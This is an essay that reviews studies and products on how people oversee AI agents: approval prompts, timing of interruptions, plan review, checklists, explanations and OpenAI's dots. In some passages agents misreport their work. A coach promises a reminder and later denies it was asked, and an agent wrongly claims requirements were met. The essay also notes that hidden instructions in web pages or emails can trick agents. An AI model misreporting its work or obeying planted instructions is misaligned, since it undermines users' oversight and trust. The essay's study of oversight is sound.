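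The researchers argue that people wanted control because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply because the stakes were high. They had rated the submission check as the highest-stakes task, and it produced the least demand for approval. But in that task OpenClaw only recommended a file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The comparison is therefore partly between an agent that acts and one that advises. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. The email task also had the lowest success score and always came second, so the quality of the result and the order of the tasks may have played a part.

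A smaller surprise was that OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without telling the students. Eight of the 20 commented on this, and one objected specifically that the agent had "failed to mention" the file. Asking first would be excessive for a file that anyone can delete, and a short notice would probably have been enough.

When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. The researchers also proposed standing rules for each type of action. An agent might always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once before saving a file and remember the answer. The scores fit this idea, because average demand for approval was below the midpoint of 3 on every task except the email. But individual scores varied widely, so some students wanted to be asked about harmless tasks too. Nobody tried the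 proposed rules, and the students might have found a prompt for every email tiresome after a month.

The DoubleAgents results suggest the same boundary, since people were far more comfortable with an agent that drafts emails than with one that sends them. Both studies recruited small groups at universities and used email, where a mistake can embarrass the sender. They provide less evidence about actions that nobody else sees, such as renewing a subscription.

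### When the right setting changes

Rules for types of action work best when a person wants the same thing each time the action comes up. Three of SpotMe's 16 participants could not choose a single ceiling because what they wanted varied. One of them wanted the ceiling at assist for unfamiliar topics, and at ask when he felt confident or preferred to think something through himself. A participant who chose silence wanted an exception if she was "completely misinterpreting the data". SpotMe had no setting for this, and it would be hard to add one without weakening the ceiling. The agent would have to decide when she was wrong enough to need help, and she had chosen silence to stop it from making that kind of decision.

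Students in a study by Abbas and colleagues used a daily-planning coach for two weeks of ordinary life. They chose the times of their morning and evening check-ins in advance, but they couldn't know what they would be doing at those times. One morning the coach proposed an hour or two of concentrated work to a student who had a migraine. The student finally answered "No thanks" after the coach had suggested doing the work later, then immediately after the student felt better, and then after class.

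Another student sent the coach an unrequested update after a morning check-in, listing the tasks she had finished and adding that she was having lunch. When the coach asked about her remaining tasks at an evening check-in, apparently on the same day, she replied that she was too busy to chat. The fixed schedule had the coach check in that evening but not at lunchtime, when she wanted its attention.

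Eleven of the 12 students rejected a suggestion at least once. Refusals made up an average of 4.3% of their messages in the morning and 0.6% in the evening. One version of the coach kept the same broad goal every day, while the other rotated through specific goals such as mindfulness or exercise. Students accepted more suggestions from the rotating version (10.5% of messages against 6.6%) but also refused more (3.7% against 1.2%). A designer who counted only acceptances would conclude that the rotating coach suited people better and miss the extra refusals.

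These differences are between times of day and versions of the coach, not a steady change over the 14 days. The study therefore supports settings that users can change quickly more than an agent that gradually takes on more.

An agent could instead try to adjust itself by learning from how people respond. Codellaborator, a programming assistant, changes how often it steps in based on which suggestions its user ignores. The coaching conversations show that such signals can be ambiguous. In 109 of the 336 conversations, the student left the coach's last message unanswered. Some may have been annoyed, but others may have been in class or had nothing to add. The coach also replied to every message, so students could end a conversation only by not answering. When one student said "Bye", it replied with a farewell, and when she said "Bye" again, it sent another.

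Students also tried to configure the coach by talking to it, and it sometimes agreed to requests it couldn't carry out. One evening a student asked it to remind her about a database course, and it promised to make a note. The next day she asked what the task had been, and it said she hadn't mentioned one.

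## Experiments on timing, plan review and explanation

SpotMe's users chose their own settings, so their choices can't show whether other settings would have served them better. In an experiment, researchers decide how the agent behaves, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure what people do. Recent experiments have tested when an agent should offer help, whether people should review its plans, and how it should explain itself.

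### A programming assistant that speaks first

For *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues built three versions of a programming assistant, and 18 computer science students used all of them. One version helped only when a student sent a chat message or wrote a comment in the code. Another also offered help unasked, for example when the student ran the program or stopped typing. The full version, Codellaborator, did the same but made the agent visible, with its own cursor and a bubble showing what it was doing. It also let students attach a conversation to a particular line of code.

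All three versions ran on GPT-4 with the same instructions. Each student wrote three small Python programs, one with each version, and had up to 30 minutes for each. The researchers varied the order and assigned the programs to versions at random.

| Average | Help on request only | Proactive, hidden | Proactive, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of disruption, out of 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
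| Awareness of the agent's actions, out of 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Both proactive versions disrupted students more than the one that waited for a request. On average, the visible agent was less disruptive than the hidden one and gave students better awareness, but neither difference was statistically significant, even though the paper's abstract presents both as benefits of the visible agent. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. Even a clear improvement might have come from the conversations attached to the code rather than from the cursor. Eight students said that seeing the agent helped them follow it, while four found it distracting.

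Students took in each response about 15 seconds faster with the proactive versions, but they didn't finish their programs significantly faster. Programs took just under 17 minutes on average. Pu and colleagues think that well-timed help may be easier to understand. There may also have been less to read, since many of the unrequested messages only acknowledged a finished piece of code and offered more help. The statistical test treated 857 exchanges from 18 people as independent, so it overstates how certain the time saving is.

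The researchers logged 1,004 episodes. Each began with a message from the student or the agent and ended when the student moved on. The agent stepped in unasked 398 times. Students engaged with the help 212 times and ignored or missed it 138 times. The other 48 cases were disruptions, in which the student stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or reversed it.

Help worked best when there was something new to discuss. Students engaged with two-thirds of the interventions that followed a run of the program. Debugging accounted for about a quarter of all episodes but only four disruptions. Writing planned code accounted for 18 disruptions, the figure Pu and colleagues stress, but it also had the most episodes, so its disruption rate was only about 5%. The rate was about 11% across the stages that drew less attention, such as designing the program and tidying up code.

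Pauses were a poor signal for when to offer help. Students who stopped typing were often thinking hard, though the researchers had expected them to have attention to spare, and they preferred to ask for help once their own attempts had failed. Selecting text was just as ambiguous. One SpotMe user highlighted text so that the agent would notice it, but some of these students did it out of habit, to focus their own attention, and got help they didn't want.

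### Letting the user decide how long a pause means "stuck"

The puzzle experiment by Luo and colleagues also treated a pause as a sign that someone needed help, but let players set a timer for how long the pause had to be. Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent per second and 5 cents for every move the AI made. Their bonus was the average amount they had left. Of the three groups of 22 players, one used the timer, one pressed a button for help, and one had no AI.

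The evidence that people viewed the AI more favourably with the timer is fairly weak. They rated its helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 with the timer and 4.1 with the button, but this difference was not statistically significant. It became significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or how much of the puzzles they had solved. Those adjustments are questionable because the way help arrives can affect both. Across five kinds of rating and three possible adjustments, the timer was rated significantly higher in four of 15 comparisons.

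The AI also did little to improve the players' results. People without it got about as far through the puzzles as the timer group and had slightly more money left. Those with the AI wasted fewer moves but paid for the moves it made. Their opinion of the AI is therefore weak evidence of whether it was worth its price.

The AI always calculated the shortest solution, yet some players thought its moves were random or pointless, and one suspected it of choosing "incorrect moves on purpose". It never explained its moves, and five players either complained that they couldn't follow its reasoning or asked for explanations.

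In the group without AI, ten of the 12 players who planned their moves said they would rather ask for help, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted help after failed attempts. A pause may be a better signal for offering help to trial-and-error players, who may have run out of ideas, than to planners, who may be making progress. An agent that detects only the pause can't tell whether a player is stuck, but letting users set the timer partly solves this because they know how they work.

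### When to speak in a group chat

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that separates the timing of a message from its content. In 35 typed conversations, 89 people in groups of two to four planned a trip or event or discussed a research question. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a list of affordable seafood restaurants in Boston. Group members then made 1,091 judgments, in which they either marked the best point in the conversation for a message and the range of points they would have accepted, or said the message should not appear at all.

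The researchers gave the same messages to 15 AI models in 28 configurations. In the live test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time. After each turn it decided whether to post the message, and its first "yes" was final.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best point | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
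| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models that decided in real time when to speak were too early far more often than too late. They posted 46.4% of messages before anyone would have accepted them, and only 1.0% after it was too late for everyone. In 92.8% of their written justifications for speaking, the models cited only the message's relevance. They explicitly considered waiting for a better moment in just 0.14%.

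Small errors add up in a live test like this. Suppose the right moment is after turn 25, and at each earlier turn the model has a 5% chance of speaking when it shouldn't. It then has about a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of speaking too early. Agents that monitor a person's work have a similar problem. SpotMe makes up to 240 decisions an hour, so if 1% of them led to needless interruptions, the user would get two or three an hour.

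For the human baseline, 56 people who had not taken part in the conversations made 192 live choices. Their accuracy was 23.7%, compared with an average of 19.0% for the models, but the margin of error on the human figure is about six points either way, so chance could explain the difference. People spoke too early in 39.7% of cases, less often than the average model. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's best point 32.8% of the time. The live task is therefore hard for both people and models, and the results don't support a general claim that people are better at it.

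The group members all chose the same best point for only 30% of messages, but for 77% there was at least one point they would all have accepted. For example, a message suggesting snacks made sense both when the group first mentioned food and when it returned to the subject much later. It is therefore more realistic for designers to aim for an acceptable moment than for the perfect one.

Only 4% of the judgments were that a message should not appear, so the benchmark tests when an agent should speak far more than whether it should speak. Participants also judged the timing in hindsight, without an agent interrupting them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences can't show whether a live message would have improved the discussion.

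### Reviewing the plan, the actions or both

Good timing gives a user the chance to consider the agent's proposal, but she still has to judge whether it is right. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two ways of involving people in that judgment. In one, they could edit the agent's plan before it started by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. In the other, they could approve, comment on or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan. The researchers recruited 248 participants online and randomly assigned them to one method, both or neither, which made four groups of 60 to 64.

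Everyone worked on the same six tasks in a simulation run with GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's initial plans were sound and three had flaws. The table shows how often the agent produced the correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set weekday alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
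| Book a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

On average, involving people made no significant difference to the results. Editing repaired some currency plans but spoiled some alarm plans that had been fine. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, which the researchers rated from 1 to 5. Before the analysis, they removed four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so unscreened users might lower the quality more.

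Overseeing the actions helped significantly only with the Japan trip. The plan required the agent to ask the user to choose an itinerary, but the agent tended to choose one itself, usually the wrong one. People overseeing its actions were able to correct this. The agent produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan had the top rating, so approving a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result.

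People reported a higher workload when they took part, and the researchers paid those who reviewed both stages for an extra ten minutes. People who edited plans were less confident in them, and those who oversaw the agent's actions were less confident in how it carried them out.

### How a reviewed plan can still mislead

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell $5,000 for euros. The first main step of the agent's plan was to log in, and the second was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with detailed sub-steps for the purchase and the sale. But the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To prevent this, the user had to split the second step in two.

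The plan included everything in the request, but its wording didn't reveal a problem in how the agent would carry it out. To notice this, users had to remember the rule of one action per step, which the tutorial had explained, and apply it to the plan.

The plan for booking a television repair had a similar problem. Its last step was to notify the user of the booking number, but the agent had no action for sending a notification, so it submitted the repair request again. Few reviewers would suspect that a notification step could lead to a duplicate request.

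In the group that could change nothing, 89% believed the currency plan would give the correct result. After the agent had carried it out, 52% still trusted the outcome, although the sale was missing every time. More people therefore noticed the mistake from the result than from the plan, but only after the agent had acted. Being able to edit the plan didn't make people significantly better at judging it. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

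He and colleagues conclude that involvement did not calibrate trust. But their measure of trust in plans has a weakness, because it compares people's answers with the researchers' rating of the plan, not with the result. In a credit-card task, 79% of the uninvolved group trusted a plan that the researchers rated as imperfect. The measure counts all of them as wrong, although the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time. For the Japan trip, people who trusted the plan are counted as right, even though the agent nearly always failed. The currency task is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust because both the plan and the result were wrong.

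Reviewing a plan is probably even harder when the agent is proactive, because the user has no request to compare it with. If an agent proposes to switch her internet provider, she can check that each step leads to a switch, but she has to realize on her own that the plan should have included asking whether she is moving.

### Finding mistakes in finished work

When an agent works unwatched, the user has to check its work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps in detail, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

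In the opening study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The record contained what they needed to catch such mistakes, but participants found it long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, shown with the assumptions the agent had made. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the designs, so these figures are only suggestive. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

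The final study compared the full record alone with an improved version that added a checklist, highlighted the evidence and linked the checklist to the evidence. Every participant used both versions and judged four finished answers with each, two right and two wrong. The answers came from real runs of the agent with GPT-5. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

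| Measure | Full record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

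People missed the same number of errors with and without the checklist, an over-reliance rate of 46%. Accuracy rose slightly with the checklist only because nobody rejected two correct answers that people had rejected without it.

When people caught an error, they took 41 seconds less with the checklist (0.65 standard deviations). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower, so the checklist may have saved no time. Averaged over all answers, the saving was only 12 seconds.

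The change in confidence is more worrying. With the full record, people felt much surer of the right answers they accepted than of the wrong ones, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the checklist, they felt about equally sure of both. Their confidence in wrong answers rose by 0.85 standard deviations, though this estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account and kept the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Users then saw the same mistake a second time, in a form that looked like an independent check. The researchers suggest that the ticks may have contributed to users' higher confidence.

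People also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Each successful check may have made them more confident in the whole answer. They couldn't tell from a list based on the agent's actions whether it had overlooked a better source, so several participants wanted a search engine to find out.

The study's design may also have hidden a benefit. Participants could use the web freely with both versions, and many did the task themselves, which may have made accuracy similar across the two. People checking a low-stakes answer at home would be less likely to do the task themselves.

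### When a full explanation did worse than none

The checklist was misleading partly because it repeated the agent's errors. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, avoided this problem by using agents whose beliefs, goals and preferences are stored in a form software can read, so the software can list the actual reasons for an action. A language model's own account may omit those reasons.

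A full explanation answers the question "Why did you do this?", while a contrastive explanation answers "Why did you do this instead of that?" In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to make coffee in the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent's colleague Ann is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The contrastive explanation of why it took its own card instead of borrowing one has only two parts, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, full explanations got longer as the number of reasons increased, while contrastive ones stayed about the same length.

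Winikoff then had people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants got a full explanation of what the system did, a contrastive one or none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Median trust scores were 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, and trust with either kind of explanation was not significantly different.

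In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. Yet when participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the full one only in those two scenarios, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the explanation that made people less likely to believe a correct action was right.

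A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. In one of those two scenarios, it explained why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what readers wanted to know. The woman with the internet bill might ask why the agent recommends a new plan instead of her old one. An answer that compares the new plan with two others she has never heard of would be short and accurate but wouldn't help her decide.

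The systems in these scenarios behaved correctly, so higher trust was appropriate. But no participant had to spot a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations help people tell good actions from bad ones. The explanations might only make people more trusting, and the checklist study shows how that can go wrong.

### Where satisfaction, control, speed and correct reliance part

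These experiments measured different things, and an improvement on one measure often did not carry over to another.

| Experiment | Opinion or confidence | Sense of control | Speed | Correct results or judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive programming help, Pu and colleagues | More disruption | No significant difference | Faster per response, not per program | Nearly everyone finished |
| Timer instead of button, Luo and colleagues | Higher ratings, but only after adjustment | Similar comments | Similar progress | Similar precision |
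| Reviewing plans and actions, He and colleagues | Less confidence | Not compared | More time with both | No average gain |
| Checklist, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | More confidence | Not compared | Errors found faster | Same number of errors missed |
| Contrastive instead of full explanation, Winikoff | More trust, mixed preferences | Not compared | Not compared | No mistakes to catch |

Users' confidence was a poor guide to results. It fell when they reviewed plans and actions and rose when they used the checklist, but neither design led to significantly more correct outcomes. A team that tested only for confidence would keep the checklist and drop the reviews. Users would then lose the chance to correct the agent's actions, and those corrections made a real difference to the Japan trip.

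Few of the experiments measured perceived control. In the programming study, the survey scores for control didn't differ significantly, yet several students said in interviews that they had lost control, and one felt they were "fighting against the AI". A short questionnaire may miss such moments because people average over the whole session. High scores are also hard to interpret, since people can feel more in control than they are.

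The time savings were mostly on individual steps. A student who understands each message faster can still spend the saved time on extra messages, and a reviewer who finds one error faster may stop looking for others. For an agent meant to save people time, the most useful measure is how long the whole job takes, including checking the result and fixing mistakes. None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure that.

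### Small groups, short sessions and older models

With 12 or 18 people, an experiment can reliably detect only large effects, so many of the results showing no difference are inconclusive, including those for the visible cursor and the checklist. The plan study's finding of no average benefit deserves more weight because the researchers chose the number of participants to detect a moderate effect.

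The sessions were also short, so people had little time to learn where an agent tends to fail. They had five minutes for a puzzle and about the same to check an answer, and nobody used an agent for more than a couple of hours. They were probably more careful than usual, because checking was their task. One participant in the checklist study said that in everyday use they could "shut [their] brain off".

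Two of the experiments used models that are now several generations old. A current model would probably not put two currency transactions into one step if it knew the rule about actions. But better plans would not necessarily make plan review more useful. In the plan study, editing raised the success rate on the currency task from 0% to about 12% and lowered it on the alarm task from about 92% to 79%. If all plans resembled these two and every failure were equally bad, editing would do more good than harm only if slightly more than half of the plans were flawed. As models improve, fewer plans will need repair, and users will have more chances to make a good plan worse. But reviewing plans that involve money could still be worthwhile, because a wrong bank transfer does far more harm than a wrong alarm.

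The checklist study has a similar limit, since the researchers made half of the answers wrong. Suppose a better agent gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and people misjudge right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did when shown the full record. They would accept about 23 wrong answers and reject about 79 right ones, so most of their mistakes would be under-reliance. They might also become less watchful as errors became rarer and miss a larger share of the 50.

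Better models may not solve the timing problem as quickly. The recent models in the group-chat benchmark still spoke too early in nearly half of the live cases, and letting them see five more turns raised their accuracy by only about three points. Some of the information they needed was not yet in the conversation, because the group hadn't decided what to discuss next.

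## Controls in released agents and how people use them

Released agents work for weeks on people's own email and money, which no laboratory session reproduces. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December. Meta's Muse, a similar agent, is already free for everyone, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK*. Each dot has its own browser on OpenAI's computers, so it can keep working after its user closes the app.

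### What a dot may look at in the background

Users choose which apps, such as email, a calendar or file storage, to connect to an OpenAI dot, and can disconnect any of them later. Between conversations, the dot reviews those apps and runs scheduled checks. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) describes this work as read-only. According to KBY Technologies, background research can't send emails, change anything in the user's apps or control the user's computer or browser.

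This is a product version of what many SpotMe users wanted, an agent that may see a lot but do little. A dot with access to the woman's inbox could notice the $18 increase and compare other plans without being able to sign her up for one.

Read-only access still exposes everything the dot reads. The woman was happy for her agent to see messages from companies but not from friends, and connecting an email account gives it both. Businesses can be more selective. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of its help articles, lists a setting that stops a workspace from accessing Outlook emails with chosen sensitivity labels. The woman could instead have her bills sent to a separate email address and connect only that one. KBY Technologies similarly suggests starting with one low-risk app instead of the main inbox, although most people's bills arrive there.

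Users have less control over what a dot remembers. It starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so it may know a good deal about a user before they connect anything. According to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), users can't currently view, edit or delete individual dot memories. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories, but the dot keeps what it already has. Deleting the dot also deletes its memory, but that is a drastic way to correct one wrong belief.

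### Which steps need the user

According to OpenAI's help pages, the user has to take over and complete the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. Plus and Pro users in the United States can also let a dot pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which holds their cards, if they approve the purchase.

A separate setting, with three choices, controls how the dot opens websites. Under "Always ask", it asks before opening each new site. OpenAI also offers "Always allow" but does not recommend it.

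Signing in also needs the user's approval. She picks a saved login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the browser's cookies. If a session lasts a month and the dot visits the site every day, one approval covers about 30 visits. This spares her repeated prompts, but she may have forgotten the approval by the time the dot uses it for something new.

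These arrangements don't clearly cover the internet bill. Switching providers might involve no booking or same-day payment, only a form that commits the woman to a twelve-month contract. To be safe, she would need a standing rule that the dot must never agree to a contract without asking her.

Dots accept such rules. KBY Technologies' example is a rule that lets a dot draft emails but requires it to check before sending them, which is the boundary that the students using OpenClaw wanted. KBY Technologies calls the feature Custom Instructions, whereas OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls it Custom Rules. ChatGPT also has a general feature named Custom Instructions, so a user could easily write her rule in the wrong place and might not find out until the dot did what she thought she had forbidden.

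### Following the work and stopping it

The activity view, which OpenAI added on 2 December, lists what a dot has done, is doing and will do next. Users can open a task to see each step. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can also stop or redirect a task from there. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study commonly wanted to do both.

Xcelcor advises users to open the activity view once a week. This is realistic for most people, but a mistake could go unnoticed for almost seven days. The list of upcoming work could help more if the user checks it in time.

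SpotMe makes a useful comparison.

| Control or explanation | Dots | SpotMe |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Connect or disconnect each app; ask before opening new websites | Turn each of three channels on or off |
| Initiative | Read-only work in the background; approval for payments, bookings and sign-ins | One ceiling: silence, ask or assist |
| Scope | Custom rules in the user's own words | Switches for eight kinds of support |
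| Undo | Pausing, disconnecting and signing out prevent further actions but reverse none | Seldom needed, because it only sends messages |
| Explanation of actions | Steps of each task | What it captured, how it interpreted this and what it weighed up |
| Explanation of inaction | No category for help it considered and dropped | Entries for selected decisions to stay silent |

The dot's activity view shows what the dot did more clearly than why. A list of steps might show that the dot opened the bill, visited three providers and drafted a message, but not necessarily that it had assumed the woman was staying at her address. An activity view organised around tasks also has no place to show the dot's reasons for staying silent.

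One SpotMe user kept every channel on but set the ceiling at silence, so the agent followed her work and spoke only when asked. A dot's owner could try to get the same behavior with a custom rule. Pausing the dot wouldn't work, because a paused agent also stops following events.

Revoking a permission can be harder than granting it. Xcelcor found instructions for disconnecting 1Password, a password manager, but no help page for ChatGPT's own password manager, so it could not explain how to remove a login saved there. Xcelcor checked the settings against OpenAI's help pages but did not try them on an account, so it did not establish how reliably a dot follows them.

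### Documented limits and advertised abilities

OpenAI's help pages describe more limited user control than *Introducing dots*, where one heading is "You're always in control". According to the help pages, a web page, email or document can contain hidden instructions that trick a dot into an action its user didn't ask for, and OpenAI's defences reduce this risk without eliminating it. An approval prompt protects against such tricks only if the user notices that the proposed action is odd.

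OpenAI gives even less evidence for its claims about how useful dots are. The Japanese announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), promises access to more than 4,000 apps and help that arrives before the user thinks of asking. Anyone can check the number of apps, but the quality of the help depends on how often people want what the dot offers, and OpenAI's announcements give examples of this, like the internet bill, instead of error rates.

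Ortiz offers a little independent evidence. She had been sceptical of agents, but she set up a dot on a whim and began to receive notifications without entering anything else. Some of its observations amazed her. This is one journalist's experience, and she doesn't say how many notifications were useless. But it shows that a dot can start taking the initiative before its user has thought about any settings, so the defaults matter. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, and administrators who don't want them have to opt out.

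### How approval and interruption change with experience

Coding agents have been in wide use for longer than personal agents, and their makers can count how often people approve actions or interrupt them. Anthropic did this for Claude Code, its coding agent, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

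Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the change in settings may explain part of the increase in interruptions. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The two groups may therefore object to the agent's work equally often. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

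Most experienced users had not given up approvals altogether. A little under 60% of their sessions ran without full automatic approval.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This sort of oversight takes less of the user's attention, but it works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, which Operator often failed to do.

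Anthropic also found that its own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People with calibrated trust would intervene less as an agent improves, so the drop is consistent with it, but the figures don't show whether the interventions that staff stopped making were unnecessary.

Applying any of this to dots is risky. A programmer usually starts the task, sits in front of the screen for at least some of it and can run the code to see whether it works. The woman with the internet bill did not start the task and may be asleep while it runs. She can't interrupt an action she doesn't know about, so if she turned off approvals as readily as experienced programmers do, she would lose that form of oversight and couldn't replace it with interruptions.

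### Does approving nearly everything mean people have stopped reading?

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). People often cite such figures as evidence of approval fatigue, in which users who get too many prompts start approving them without reading them. Some products now replace some user approvals with automated checks.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are fatigued, because careful and careless users can have the same rate. If 70 of an agent's 1,000 permission requests are for unwanted actions, a user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% of the requests. A user who refuses 7% at random also approves 93%, but allows about 65 of the 70 unwanted actions.

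For the same reason, the 93% approval rate can't be used directly in Horvitz's rule, which requires the share of *unwanted* actions that users approve. The overall rate mostly reflects wanted actions. To calculate the share for unwanted actions, a company would have to find out which approved actions users would have refused if they had understood them.

There is also a reasonable case for sometimes approving prompts without reading them. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a prompt properly, one prompt in 200 proposes something bad, and careful reading catches half of those. The user then has to read for just over an hour, or 400 prompts, to stop one bad action. That is too long to spend preventing a badly named file, but probably well worth it to avoid a year's contract at the wrong address.

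Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this argument about computer security in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He estimated that if people spent even one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid fraudulent sites, that time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from such fraud. He argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a reasonable trade-off, and that the people who give the advice treat users' time as if it had no value.

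The argument is strong when the prompts all concern actions that are about equally dangerous. It is weaker when an agent uses the same kind of box to ask about trivial and serious actions. A user can sensibly decide to skim the box because it nearly always concerns a file, and then skim one about an email to her landlord because she can't tell that it matters more without reading it.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because actions within those limits no longer needed approval. This figure doesn't show whether staff read the remaining prompts any more carefully.

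### What happened with browser warnings

Web browsers offer the longest record of people clicking through prompts. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fraud | 9.1% | 18.0% |
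| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These results show that people heed some warnings, contrary to the common belief that they ignore them all. At least three-quarters of people turned back when a browser warned of malicious software or fraud. They ignored certificate warnings more often, but they had good reason to if Herley was right. He had argued that practically all of those warnings were false alarms, often caused by a site's owner forgetting to renew a certificate.

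The gap between the two browsers suggests that design also matters. Their warnings looked different and took a different number of clicks to dismiss. Firefox could also remember that a user had accepted a site's certificate and not show her the same warning again. Since people choose their browsers, some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of users.

However, false alarms can't fully explain why people stop paying attention to warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people viewing repeated security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped considerably on the second viewing, too early for people to have learned that a warning is usually wrong. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better. Varying approval prompts might help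 too, but the changes would soon stop seeming new if an agent needed approval 50 times a day.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. The agent should stop sending prompts that people skip because they have correctly judged them harmless, but if people skip prompts because they all look the same, it should make the dangerous ones look different. A company could tell the explanations apart by comparing how long people spend on routine and risky prompts. Users who skim selectively would slow down for the risky ones, while those who had stopped looking would answer both equally fast.

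### Whether users understood what they approved

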